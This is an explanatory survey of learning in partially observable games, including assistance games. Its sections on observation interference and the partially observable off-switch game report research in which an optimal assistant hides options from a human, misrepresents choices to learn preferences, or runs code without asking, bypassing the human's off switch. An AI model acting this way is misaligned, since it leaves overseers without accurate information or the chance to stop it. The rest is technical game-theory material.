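In this proof the minimiser responds to an up-to-date belief, which requires knowing the maximiser's strategy. Renault also describes a method that does not require this, based on a 1956 theorem by David Blackwell. In the first game, the minimiser tracks the share of rounds that ended top-left, which is the average payoff if the matrix is $a$, and the share that ended bottom-right, which is the average payoff if it is $b$. The minimiser tries to keep both shares from rising above 1/4. If they are 0.30 and 0.40, they are 0.05 and 0.15 too high, and the minimiser plays left with probability $0.15/0.20=0.75$. Against any maximiser, neither average exceeds 1/4 by more than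 order $1/\sqrt T$.

The formula also covers games in which the minimiser gets other signals, as both Renault and *Approachability of Convex Sets in Games with Partial Monitoring* (2011) explain. In that case, $u$ is defined using only the maximiser's strategies that give the signals the same distribution in both matrices. With visible payoffs, the first game has no such strategy when $0<p<1$. If the minimiser plays left, top gives 1 in $a$ and 0 in $b$, so the maximiser would have to avoid top. If the minimiser plays right, the maximiser would have to avoid bottom. By convention, $u(p)$ is therefore minus infinity for these $p$. At $p=0$ and $p=1$ it is 0, so $\operatorname{cav}u$ is 0 everywhere. This agrees with the direct argument, since a total of 1/2 averaged over ever more rounds tends to 0.

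In most POMGs the state changes during play, so revealing information once may not be enough. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019) adapts Aumann and Maschler's examples to a changing state. The maximiser reveals information whenever the minimiser's belief enters a range where ignoring the secret would give the maximiser a low payoff. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) considers long-run payoffs other than the average. The concave function still gives the payoff the maximiser can guarantee, but the minimiser may be unable to hold the maximiser to it, and then the game has no value.

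### Paying at the end

Under the convention of Liu and colleagues, players always know their own rewards. In a zero-sum game they therefore also know each other's, because one player's reward is the negative of the other's. Of the two games, only the one with visible payoffs fits this convention. Adding each round's payoffs to both players' observations to make the hidden version learnable would change the equilibrium value from more than 25 to 0.5. In games that aren't zero-sum, a player's payoff need not reveal anyone else's, but it may still reveal something about the state.

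There is a way to keep the convention without changing the equilibria:

1. Give both players a reward of 0 in every round.
2. Add the running total of the true payoffs to the hidden state.
3. Add one step at the end, in which both players observe the total and the minimiser pays it.

If players see only their total payoff at the end, they can't act on it, because no moves that matter remain. Whenever they choose a move, they have the same histories as they would if payoffs were hidden, and every joint policy has the same expected total, so the equilibria stay the same. Some real payoffs work like this, as in Renault's example of players who bargain over units of an asset and learn its value only at the end.

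Including the total in the state makes the model larger. Without it, the state of the 100-round game consists of the matrix and the last pair of moves, which the next observation has to include. After the first round this makes $2\cdot4=8$ states. The total can take any value from 0 to 100, so the new model has up to 808 states. Payoffs that don't fall on a regular grid can make the model much larger. With five different payoffs, there can be about 4.6 million totals, one for each way to divide the 100 rounds among the five values.

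If no player sees the running total, two states that differ only in the total produce the same observations until the last step, so the single-step weakly revealing condition fails. The multi-step condition would need sequences that reach the end of the game. Letting a dummy player see the total, as in the earlier construction for recording payoffs, avoids this, because the joint observation then determines the state and $\alpha=1$. But the number of joint observations then grows by a factor of 101, as the number of states does, which multiplies the factor $S^2O$ in the 2022 regret bound by about a million.

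A smaller model is enough if only expected payoffs matter. The hidden state can store the payoff of a single round. After round $t$, that round's payoff replaces the stored one with probability $1/t$. At the end, the stored payoff is equally likely to come from any of the 100 rounds, so paying 100 times that amount gives the right total on average. This needs only 16 states, although the final payment is much more variable.

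None of this is needed if the rules are known, since an algorithm can then average a state-based reward over the players' beliefs.

### Assistants that don't know what the human wants

In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant share one reward function, but it depends on the human's preferences, which only the human knows. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where each may also see only part of the world. The assistant does not necessarily observe the reward, which depends on the state, both players' actions and the human's preferences.

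An assistant that sees the reward could learn from it what the human wants. Suppose an assistant brings tea or coffee on ten mornings to someone who likes only one of them and can't say which, and both are equally likely. If the assistant sees the reward, it knows the answer after one cup and gets 9.5 mornings right on average. Without any signal, it gets 5 right on average. When players share a reward, extra information can't lower the value of their best joint policy, because they can always ignore it.

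Emmons and colleagues study the best joint policies, which are always Nash equilibria in a game with a shared reward. They ask whether a perfectly aligned assistant would ever interfere with what the human sees. An action counts as interference if another action has the same effect on the world and the immediate reward but gives the human a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if a person could produce the second from the first by adding noise, without knowing the state.

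In the main example, a human asks an assistant for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package for computing on graphics chips. Only some of the ten versions are available, and only some of those work with the rest of the human's software. Only the assistant knows which ones work. It can hide any versions from the list, and the human then installs one that is still listed. The payoff is 1 if that version works and 0 otherwise. If five versions are available and two of them work, a human who sees the full list succeeds with probability 2/5. If the assistant hides the three that don't work, the human always succeeds.

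Every best joint policy in this game involves interference. There is only one way to show the full list, so an assistant that always showed it could tell the human nothing about compatibility. The human doesn't need to know a code to use the shortened list, and can treat it as if it were complete.

If the assistant has no private information, some best joint policy always avoids interference, because the assistant can send the more informative signal and the human can add the missing noise and then act as before. This argument fails when the assistant knows something the human doesn't, because its choice of what to hide may reveal some of that information. In Aumann and Maschler's game, the informed player tries not to reveal information through its moves, while the assistant does so to help the human.

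The assistant also has no need to interfere if it has a free and unlimited channel to the human. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem in practice, since reading messages takes time and people may misunderstand them. They also prove that at least one optimal joint policy avoids interference, if interference is judged by the assistant's whole policy instead of by single actions. For example, a human who knows that the assistant hides exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one.

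Two further results drop the assumption that the human plays a best response. In the first, a human who picks the option with the highest immediate reward may not reveal preferences that the assistant will need later. The assistant may then misrepresent the options to see which one the human picks. This is unnecessary if the human and the assistant can message each other. An assistant that could see the reward might also be able to learn the preferences by trying the options itself.

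Second, the human may make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model in which the human chooses an option worth $v$ with probability proportional to $e^{\beta v}$, so mistakes are more likely between options of similar value. Suppose one of two settings is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A summary identifies only the better setting, so the human expects that setting to be worth 4. A full manual also gives its exact value. With $\beta=1$, the human earns 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The human earns less with the manual because it sometimes shows that the better setting is worth only 1, which makes a mistake more likely.

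### When an assistant bypasses its off switch

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. If the human is rational and knows everything the robot knows, the robot never has a reason to avoid being switched off. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that this result no longer holds when both players can have private information. They assume that the players share a payoff, know the rules and play a single round, that the human is rational, and that asking the human does not reduce the payoff.

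In their example, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the deletion code is of a legacy or a modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

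Not running the code gives a payoff of 0. If the assistant always waits, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code has an average payoff of −1, and agree on version 2.0, where the average is 2, so the expected payoff is 1. Under the best joint policy, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human then agrees only on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is $(3-1+5+0)/4=7/4$. The human can now infer that the code is modern when the assistant waits, but the assistant bypasses the human half the time. If the assistant could tell the human which code it had with a one-bit message, it could always wait, and the expected payoff would rise to 2.

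Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant knows nothing useful beyond what the human knows, some best joint policy has it always wait. If the human knows nothing useful beyond what the assistant knows, some best joint policy has it never wait. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always waits if the human sees only the first digit. If the human sees the full version number, the best joint policy has the assistant run one type of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. The extra information lets the players run the code in a better set of situations, but only if the assistant waits less often.

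Giving the assistant less information or letting it send more messages can also make it wait less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one possible message changes the best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting, but they leave open how often such cases arise in practice. More information or communication never lowers the best achievable payoff in these games, though that payoff may leave out some of what the human cares about.

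Because the game lasts one round, it makes no difference whether the assistant sees the payoff. Suppose instead that the players deleted files repeatedly on the same computer. All four payoffs in the table are different, so an assistant that saw them would know the operating system as soon as it had run any code. If the payoffs were hidden, it would have to wait until modern code came up and the human's answer revealed the version. After that, the assistant would know everything the human knew, and under some best joint policy for the remaining rounds, it would never ask again.

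## How is equilibrium learning extended from small tables to large classes of models?

A table of probabilities is practical only for a small game. If two players watch the same 10-by-10 grid of black and white pixels, there are $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) possible observations, and the regret bound for OMLE-Equilibrium grows at least in proportion to that number. The usual remedy is function approximation, in which the learner searches a class of candidate games that share a compact description, such as a formula with a few unknown constants or a neural network. The number of episodes needed then depends on the size of this class and on how hard it is to tell the candidates apart by playing.

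### Candidate games and the cost of a large class

A candidate $f$ in the class $\mathcal F$ is a complete model of the game, with its own initial state distribution, transition probabilities and emission probabilities. Qiu and colleagues assume that the true game $f^*$ is one of the candidates. This assumption, called realizability, is common to most theoretical work on reinforcement learning.

Without realizability, more data may not help. In the example of the two rescuers, with a penalty of −10 for splitting up, following sensors that are right 80% of the time is worth 2.8, but following sensors that are right 60% of the time is worth −2.8. Rescuers with the worse sensors should therefore both always go left, which is worth 0. If the true accuracy is 80% but the class contains only accuracies from 50% to 60%, the learner will settle on 60% and have the rescuers ignore their sensors, however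 many episodes it plays.

Adding candidates to a class cannot break realizability. Qiu and colleagues contrast this with Bellman completeness, which an earlier sampling method for zero-sum games with a visible state requires. A class of value functions is complete if applying one step of backward induction to any member gives another member. Adding a function can break completeness because its update may lie outside the class.

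A larger class is more likely to contain the true game, but it also contains more wrong candidates that might fit the data by luck. For any one wrong candidate, take the ratio of the probability it gives the data to the probability under the true game. The expected value of this ratio is at most 1, so the chance that it reaches $e^{\beta}$ is at most $e^{-\beta}$. With $N$ candidates, the chance that any of them beats the true game by $\beta$ in log-likelihood is at most $Ne^{-\beta}$. To keep this below $\delta$, the learner needs a margin of

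$$\beta=\log(N/\delta).$$

With $\delta=0.01$, the margin is 18.4 for a million candidates and only 32.2 for a trillion.

For an infinite class, the count to use is the covering number, which is the number of candidates needed so that every other candidate is close to one of them. For a single unknown probability, a grid with a spacing of 0.001 has about 1,000 points. For $n$ unknown probabilities, the grid has about $1{,}000^n$ points. The logarithm of that number is about $6.9\,n$, so it grows roughly in proportion to the number of unknowns. By the same rough count, the logarithm for a neural network with a million weights would be about 7 million. *Optimistic MLE* (Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2022) uses a slightly stricter count called the bracketing number, in which each candidate must lie between a lower and an upper function that nearly coincide. The standard analysis of maximum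 likelihood relies on such pairs.

### The eluder dimension

The size of the class alone can't determine how much data a player needs. A lock with 20 two-setting dials has about a million combinations, and the logarithm of a million is only 13.8. But a player who learns only whether the lock opened may need about a million tries.

The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013, measures this second kind of difficulty. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) describes it as the length of the longest sequence of tries in which the results so far never reveal the next one. A lock with three dials and eight possible combinations shows how much it depends on the feedback:

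| What the player learns from a try | Candidates | Longest sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the lock opened | 8 | 7 |
| How many dials are right | 8 | 3 |

If the player learns only whether the lock opened, then after six failures two combinations remain, and the seventh try could still succeed or fail. After seven failures, the player knows that the last combination will work. If the player learns how many dials are right, each result is a linear equation in the three unknown settings, so three independent tries determine the results of all the others. With 20 dials, the longest sequence of tries in which no result can be predicted from the earlier ones is 1,048,575 if the player learns only whether the lock opened, and at most 20 if the player learns how many dials are right.

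The full definition allows for noise and small differences. A new point $x_n$ is $\epsilon$-independent of the earlier points if two candidates satisfy

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i<n}\big(f(x_i)-f'(x_i)\big)^2}\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad |f(x_n)-f'(x_n)|>\epsilon .$$

The eluder dimension at scale $\epsilon$ is the length of the longest sequence in which every point is independent of its predecessors in this sense, using the same threshold of at least $\epsilon$ for every point. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (2021) compares this to the dimension of a vector space, which is the length of the longest sequence of vectors in which each is linearly independent of the ones before it. According to *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (2024), the eluder dimension is at most $|\mathcal F|-1$ for a finite class, which the simple lock attains, and at most of order $d\log(1/\epsilon)$ for linear functions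 of $d$ variables.

In a multi-step game, each point is a policy, and a candidate predicts the distribution of trajectories under that policy. Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues state the condition they need in these terms. Suppose that in every episode, the current model's squared errors on all earlier policies add up to at most $\Delta$. Then the models' errors on the policies the learner is about to play must add up, over $K$ episodes, to at most about $\sqrt{d\Delta K}$, times a factor for any extra exploration policies. With $d=10$, $\Delta=20$ and a million episodes, the average error is at most about 0.014.

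*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* shows that some dependence on the eluder dimension is unavoidable when a learner faces an outside opponent. The learner's regret over $T$ episodes must be at least of order $\sqrt{dT}$, where $d$ is a version of that dimension.

### The generalized eluder coefficient

Qiu and colleagues adapt the idea to two-player zero-sum games, in which player 1 maximises the value $V$ and player 2 minimises it. In episode $t$ the algorithm uses a model $\rho^t$ and plays policies $\pi^t$ and $\nu^t$. The self-play generalized eluder coefficient, or GEC, is the smallest number $d$ for which

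$$\Big|\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V_{\rho^t}^{\pi^t,\nu^t}-V_{f^*}^{\pi^t,\nu^t}\big)\Big|\le\Big[d\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{\tau<t}D_h^2(\rho^t;\sigma^\tau)\Big]^{1/2}+2H\sqrt{dHT}+\epsilon HT .$$

- The left side is the **prediction error**. It adds up the differences between the value the model predicts for the current policies and their value in the true game.
- The triple sum is the **training error**. Here $\sigma^\tau$ is the pair of policies from an earlier episode, and $D_h^2$ measures how far the model's distribution for the first $h$ steps under those policies is from the true one.
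- The last two terms allow for a **burn-in** period before the learner has much data. With $\epsilon=1/\sqrt{HT}$, they grow like $\sqrt T$.

The inequality must hold for every sequence of models in the class, provided the policies are computed from those models by the algorithm's rule. A small $d$ therefore means that models that fit past data well also make good predictions for new policies.

$D^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, which is half the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same outcome. In the sensor game, $D^2$ between models with accuracies of 0.7 and 0.8 is about 0.0054. If the true accuracy is 0.8, the model with accuracy 0.7 accumulates a training error of about 5.4 over 1,000 one-step episodes.

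The lock that only opens or stays shut has a very large GEC. Suppose the model in each episode predicts a reward of 1 for a combination that nobody has tried, but the lock stays shut. The model fits all the earlier episodes perfectly because it predicts that the combinations tried in them fail. The prediction error therefore grows by 1 per episode while the training error stays at zero. Only the burn-in terms can cover this prediction error, so $d$ must be at least about $|A|^H/(4H^3)$. For two actions, this bound is 33 with 20 steps and 4.3 million with 40.

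### Learning by sampling models

OMLE-Equilibrium finds the highest value that any plausible model gives to each plan, which is a hard optimisation problem. Qiu and colleagues instead draw a plausible model at random, an approach called posterior sampling. Practical approximations include training several models in parallel and adding noise to the steps of a gradient method.

The chance of drawing model $f$ in episode $t$ is proportional to

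$$p^0(f)\,\exp\Big(\gamma V_f^*+\tfrac12\sum_{\tau<t}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\mathbf P_f(\tau_h)\Big).$$

The prior $p^0(f)$ is the weight of model $f$ before any data. The double sum is the log-likelihood of the record, where $\tau_h$ is the observations and actions in the first $h$ steps of episode $\tau$. The bonus $\gamma V_f^*$ favours models in which player 1's equilibrium value is high, which encourages exploration in the same way as the optimistic values in OMLE-Equilibrium.

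To learn a policy for player 1, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Draw a model with these weights, compute a Nash equilibrium of that model, and give player 1 their part of it, $\pi^t$. Discard player 2's part.
2. Compute new weights, with $-\gamma V_f^{\pi^t,*}$ in place of the bonus and possibly a different $\gamma$. Here $V_f^{\pi^t,*}$ is the value of $\pi^t$ in model $f$ when player 2 makes the best reply. Draw a second model with these weights.
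3. Give player 2 the best reply to $\pi^t$ in the second model. Player 2 is the "exploiter", whose job is to find player 1's weaknesses.
4. Play an episode with these two policies and add the trajectory to the record.

A mirrored run, in which player 1 is the exploiter, produces the policies for player 2.

A penalty kick shows why the algorithm needs an exploiter. The kicker shoots left or right while the goalkeeper dives left or right, and a goal is worth 1 to the kicker. The kicker always scores if the goalkeeper dives to the opposite side from the shot. In model A, a goalkeeper who dives to the same side as the shot always saves it. Model B is the same except that half the shots to the right go in even if the goalkeeper dives right. In the equilibrium of model A, both players choose each side half the time, and the kicker scores with probability 1/2. In the equilibrium of model B, both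 choose right with probability 2/3, and the kicker scores with probability 2/3.

Suppose A is the true game, both models have the same prior weight, and $\gamma=12$ in both bonuses. The bonus makes B $e^{12(2/3-1/2)}\approx7.4$ times as likely as A, so the algorithm draws B in the first episode with probability 0.88. The kicker then shoots right two-thirds of the time. This kicker would score in the true game with probability 4/9 against a goalkeeper who followed B's equilibrium, only 0.06 below the true equilibrium value. The kicker would score just a third of the time if the goalkeeper always dived right.

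The exploiter usually finds this reply. The kicker's policy has a worst-case value of 1/3 in model A and 2/3 in model B, so the exploiter's weights favour A by a factor of $e^{4}\approx55$. With probability 0.98, the goalkeeper therefore acts on model A and dives right. After ten saves on the right, the likelihood reduces B's weight by a factor of 32, and the chance of drawing B for the kicker falls from 0.88 to 0.19. After twenty saves, it is below 1%.

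### The regret bound

Qiu and colleagues measure regret in each episode by adding up what the two players could gain by deviating. They prove that the expected total over $T$ episodes is at most

$$12\sqrt{d_{\text{GEC}}\,H\,T\,(\omega_p+\omega_q)} .$$

The terms $\omega_p$ and $\omega_q$ measure how little weight the main player's and the exploiter's priors put near the true game. If the class is finite and the priors weight all candidates equally, both terms are at most $\log|\mathcal F|$. For an infinite class, the logarithm of a covering number replaces $\log|\mathcal F|$.

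The proof splits player 1's shortfall into two differences. The first is between the equilibrium value and what player 1 earned against the exploiter. The second is between those earnings and what player 1 would have earned against a perfect exploiter. In the penalty kick, with the kicker acting on model B and the goalkeeper on model A, the first difference is 1/6 and the second is 0. The bonuses make it unlikely that the sampled models are too pessimistic for the player who uses them. Apart from any remaining pessimism, each difference is at most a prediction error. The GEC bounds this error in terms of the training error, which the likelihood in the weights keeps small.

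To apply the theorem to a particular kind of game, one needs a bound on its GEC. Qiu and colleagues give two for games with hidden states, up to logarithmic factors:

| Type of game | Bound on the GEC |
|---|---|
| $\alpha$-weakly revealing | $H^3O^3A^2B^2S^2/\alpha^2$ |
| Decodable | $H^3O^3A^2B^2$ |

Here the two players have $A$ and $B$ actions, respectively. A game is decodable if each observation can come from only one state, although the learner doesn't know which. For example, the states could be rooms in a building, where each room has 100 different photographs of itself and the players see a random one on entering. No two rooms share a photograph, but the players don't know at first which photographs show the same room.

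The bound is loose even for a small game. For a weakly revealing game with ten steps, two states, four observations, two actions per player, $\alpha=0.6$ and 1,000 candidate models, the GEC bound is about 11 million and the regret bound is about $476{,}000\sqrt T$. The two players' possible gains can't add up to more than 10 in an episode, so the theorem is uninformative until about 2.3 billion episodes. It guarantees an average total gain of at most 0.1 per episode only after about 23 trillion episodes. These figures are only orders of magnitude, since the GEC bound leaves out constants and logarithms.

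Most of this number of episodes comes from the horizon and the constant 12, which together multiply it by 1.44 million. Without them, the bound would be 16 million episodes, compared with 76 million for the original OMLE-Equilibrium bound on a game of the same size. The size of the class matters much less. Going from 1,000 candidates to a million only doubles the number of episodes, whereas doubling the number of observations multiplies it by eight.

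### What the sampling method leaves out

The factor $O^3$ largely defeats the purpose of function approximation. For the players who watch a grid of 100 pixels, it is about $10^{90}$, even if the class contains only a few candidates. The number of observations does not appear in the general theorem, so a better bound on the GEC could remove this factor without changing the algorithm.

Qiu and colleagues also assume that both players see the same history, which includes every observation and both players' past actions. This makes the games much easier to analyse, because the players always have the same belief about the hidden state and don't have to guess what the other has seen, but it excludes poker. The rescuers' problem is a team game, but it shows how sharing observations can change a game's value. With a penalty of −2, rescuers who see only their own readings earn at most 5.36. If they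 both saw both readings, they could always choose the same door and earn 6.

The proof might not need the players to share observations. It relies on each sampled model having an equilibrium with a single value, and finite zero-sum games have one even when each player sees only their own signals. But Qiu and colleagues don't prove this extension. Games that aren't zero-sum are harder to include because their equilibria can have different values, which leaves no single quantity for the main player and the exploiter to push in opposite directions. Qiu and colleagues leave these games to future work. A second version of their algorithm does cover opponents whom the learner doesn't control.

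Like the theorem for OMLE-Equilibrium, this one measures efficiency in episodes, not computation. Sampling exactly from the weights may be hard for a large class, and the algorithm must also solve each sampled game, which is at least as hard as solving a POMDP.

### Models built from predictions

Single-player research has gone further in removing the number of observations from the bounds. Much of it uses predictive state representations (PSRs), which use predictions instead of hidden states to describe the system.

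In the game with three rooms and a bell, the bell rings only in room A, and moving takes the players from C to B, from B to A and from A to C. A PSR for this game needs only three predictions: the probabilities of hearing the bell now, after one move and after two moves. If all rooms are equally likely, each is 1/3. If the players then hear no bell, they are not in room A, and the predictions become 0, 1/2 and 1/2. After a move, the predictions become 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

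Chen and colleagues measure the complexity of a PSR by its rank, the number of independent directions in which the predictions can vary. The rank is never more than the number of hidden states in an equivalent POMDP and may be much smaller. PSRs are also more general than POMDPs with finitely many states, since Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues note that some PSRs have no such equivalent over an infinite horizon.

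A game with low rank can still take exponentially many episodes to learn. The hidden lock does, even though its rank is at most 2 because it needs only a good and a bad state at each step. Chen and colleagues therefore add a condition called B-stability, which limits how much errors can grow. A PSR is B-stable with constant $\Lambda$ if, whatever policy the player follows, an error in the current predictions becomes at most $\Lambda$ times as large in the probabilities of everything that could happen until the end of the episode.

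For weakly revealing POMDPs, $\Lambda$ is at most $\sqrt S/\alpha$. For decodable POMDPs, it is 1, even if the player needs the last $m$ observations and the actions between them to identify the state. The bell game would be decodable with $m=2$ if the players had to move at every step. They would be in A if they heard the bell now, in C if they heard it one step ago, and in B otherwise. If they may also stay where they are, the game isn't decodable for any $m$, since players who stay in B or C hear only silence. It is still weakly revealing, because they could find out where they are by moving.

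With total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Chen and colleagues' algorithms find an $\epsilon$-optimal policy in about

$$\frac{d\,A\,U_A\,H^2\,\Lambda^2\log N}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes. Here $d$ is the rank, $U_A$ is the number of action sequences in the tests, and $N$ is the covering number of the class. One of the algorithms is a form of posterior sampling. For a decodable problem with rank 2, four actions, ten steps and 1,000 candidates, the formula gives about 55 million episodes for an error of 1% of the maximum reward. For a two-player decodable game of the same size, with four joint actions and four observations, Qiu and colleagues' bound gives about 14 billion, even without its constant. The size of this gap suggests that much of the cost comes from the analysis and not from having an opponent.

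### Continuous observations

Sensors often return a continuous value rather than one of a few labels, and any bound that grows with the number of possible observations is then infinite. The weakly revealing condition also becomes misleading. Suppose a sensor that is right 80% of the time displays each reading in one of 100 random shades. The shades carry no information, but they reduce $\alpha$ from 0.6 to 0.06, because $\alpha$ depends on squared differences in probability, and splitting a difference across 100 shades shrinks the sum of its squares.

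Observability avoids this problem by adding up the absolute differences. A game is $\gamma$-observable if, whenever two beliefs about the state differ, the distributions of observations they produce differ by at least $\gamma$ times as much. For the sensor above, $\gamma=0.6$ with or without the shades. The definition also works for continuous readings. If the sensor returns −1 or 1 depending on the state, plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, then $\gamma\approx0.68$.

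Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues prove that a single player can learn a near-optimal policy in an observable POMDP from a number of episodes that doesn't depend on the number of possible observations. They change the earlier proof in two ways. That proof recovers the mixture of states with the standard inverse of the emission matrix, which can amplify errors more when there are more observations, so they add a correction term that keeps the amplification bounded. They also write the total prediction error as a sum with one term for each combination of a past and a future, and bound the whole sum in a way that doesn't depend on the number of terms.

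Their algorithm generalizes OMLE, and Liu, Szepesvári and Jin already treat the players as one when they bound prediction errors in games. The statistical half of the result may therefore carry over to POMGs, but the equilibrium half is less clear. With continuous observations, each player has infinitely many deterministic plans, so the matrix game is no longer finite and Nash's theorem doesn't guarantee an equilibrium. There seems to be no comparable theorem yet for games with continuous observations.

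### Who affects whom, and who knows what

All these methods assume that someone has already found a good description of the game. Altabaa and Yang ask how to tell from the structure of a problem whether a compact description exists. Their models list every variable, including hidden quantities, observations and actions, and specify which earlier variables directly affect it. For an action, these are the things the player knows when choosing it. The procedure is as follows:

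1. Draw an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects.
2. Delete all arrows that point to actions.
3. At each point in time, find the smallest set of earlier variables that separates past observations from future ones, so that no chain of influence connects them except through this set.
4. Count the possible combinations of values of these variables. The largest count over time is an upper bound on the rank.

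In a POMG, the separating set is the hidden state, but a problem can have low rank without a hidden state. Suppose each observation depends only on the previous two observations and actions. With three observations and two actions, the rank is at most $3^2\cdot2^2=36$, however long the game lasts. If each observation depends on the whole past, the bound is $6^9$, or about 10 million, after nine steps and grows sixfold with each further step.

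Because of the second step in the procedure, the players' knowledge doesn't affect the bound. In one of Altabaa and Yang's examples, a sender transmits symbols over a noisy channel to a receiver, who tries to reconstruct a changing source. The sender sees the source and the channel's output, the receiver sees only the output, and both remember everything they have seen. With four possible source values and two symbols, the rank is still at most 8. The players' knowledge determines which policies are available and what the equilibria are, but it doesn't make the environment harder to predict.

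Altabaa and Yang's algorithm requires informative future observations as well as a low rank. It works in two stages. In the first, all players ignore their own rewards and explore together. They follow the policy that leads to the trajectories about which the current model is least certain, with some random actions added. When even this policy is expected to find little uncertainty, the model is accurate for every joint policy. In the second stage, the algorithm computes a Nash or coarse correlated equilibrium of the model, which is an approximate equilibrium of the true game.

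Altabaa and Yang's method covers any number of players, private observations and rewards that aren't zero-sum. It needs only one equilibrium computation, while OMLE-Equilibrium and the sampling method need at least one per episode, but they assume that a procedure for this computation is available. Their bound is very loose because it contains the seventh power of the number of combinations in the separating set. In their example with 20 interchangeable agents, that number is at most 1,764, so this factor alone can reach about $5\times10^{22}$.

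| Work | Players | What a policy may use | Role of the number of observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Szepesvári and Jin | Any number, any rewards | The player's own history | Polynomial |
| Qiu and colleagues | Two, zero-sum | The shared history | Cubic in the GEC bounds for weakly revealing and decodable games |
| Chen and colleagues | One | The player's own history | Only through $\Lambda$ and the size of the class |
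| Liu, Netrapalli and colleagues | One | The player's own history | None for observable POMDPs |
| Altabaa and Yang | Any number, any rewards | Whatever the model specifies | Polynomial |

### Many players

In a general POMG, the numbers of joint actions and joint observations grow exponentially with the number of players, and none of these results avoids that growth. When the state is visible, newer algorithms can avoid it for actions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Q-FTRL, whose sample complexity grows with the sum of the players' numbers of actions instead of their product. For ten players with three actions each, the sum is 30 and the product is 59,049. Q-FTRL finds a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and a coarse correlated equilibrium in general games. In the two-player zero-sum case, its sample complexity is optimal up to logarithmic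 factors.

*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) combines this kind of saving with function approximation. In a robust game, players prepare for the worst case within a set of possible transition probabilities. The paper assumes that certain quantities are linear in $d$ known features and obtains regret of order $d\,\max_iA_i\,H^2\sqrt T$, where $A_i$ is the number of actions of player $i$. There can be infinitely many states, but the players must see the state.

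When the state is hidden, avoiding exponential growth in the number of players has so far required much more structure. Jordan and Kamgarpour do so with quasi-polynomial complexity for a family of games in which each player controls a separate part of the state and the players affect each other only through their rewards.

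## What can be learned when the opponent is not under the learner's control?

Most guarantees so far are for self-play, where the algorithm controls every player and can direct them to collect the data it needs. A learner that controls only one player can't do this. Liu and colleagues point out that if the other players keep choosing very bad policies, large parts of the game may never be reached, and the learner will lack the information to compute an equilibrium. The usual goal is instead to earn a high reward against whatever policies the other players use, which requires a standard for what counts as high.

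### Three benchmarks

The most cautious benchmark is the maximin value, $\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_{-1}}V_1(\pi_1,\pi_{-1})$, which is the most the learner can guarantee even if all the other players play against it. In a two-player zero-sum game, this is the equilibrium value. A second benchmark is the best fixed policy in hindsight, the single policy that would have earned the most against the policies the opponents actually played. Policy regret also compares the learner with the best fixed policy, but it accounts for how the opponents would have reacted to that policy.

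Suppose two players meet in every episode and each chooses to cooperate or defect. Both earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The table shows the learner's reward per episode, excluding the first.

| Opponent | Learner | Learner earns | Maximin value | Best policy in hindsight | Best policy, counting reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
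| Copies the learner's previous policy | Always defects | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Always cooperates | Always cooperates | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

A learner who always defects against the copying opponent has no regret by the first two benchmarks, because the opponent defected in every episode and defecting is the best reply. But if the learner had always cooperated, the opponent would have cooperated too and the learner would have earned 3 per episode, so the policy regret is 2 per episode.

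The policy-regret benchmark is never lower than the maximin value, because a policy earns at least as much against the opponent's response to it as against the worst possible opponent. An algorithm with low policy regret therefore also has low regret against the maximin value.

Liu, Wang and Jin proved in 2022 that competing with the best policy in hindsight can take exponentially many episodes, even when the state is visible. For example, an opponent that remembers the learner's actions might give a prize only if the last 20 match a secret code. With two actions to choose from at each step, there are about a million possible codes, and the best policy in hindsight enters the right one every time. The maximin value of this game is zero, since the opponent could always keep the prize, so a learner who never finds the code has no regret relative to that value. Qiu and colleagues note that learners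 can compete with the best policy in hindsight if the opponent's full policy becomes known, but they consider it more realistic that it stays hidden.

### When the learner doesn't know what the opponent has seen

With hidden states, even the maximin value can be out of reach. Liu and colleagues prove this for a learner who sees only its own observations and actions. For any $L$ and $k$, they construct a two-player zero-sum game whose horizon and numbers of states, actions and observations grow at most in proportion to $L$. With probability at least one half, the learner's total shortfall over $k$ episodes is at least of order

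$$\min\{2^L,\,k\}.$$

The learner therefore does badly in a fixed share of its episodes until it has played about $2^L$ of them, even though the game satisfies the weakly revealing condition with $\alpha=1$ and the opponent always plays the same deterministic policy. The learner knows this policy, the rewards and the transition probabilities, and lacks only the emission matrices.

In the construction, the learner is like a burglar who starts in the north or south wing of a building with equal probability. On each floor the burglar takes one of two corridors, not knowing which one has a camera. The guard sees where the burglar is whenever the burglar passes a camera, and otherwise sees nothing. At the end the guard searches one wing, and the burglar earns 1 if it is the wrong one.

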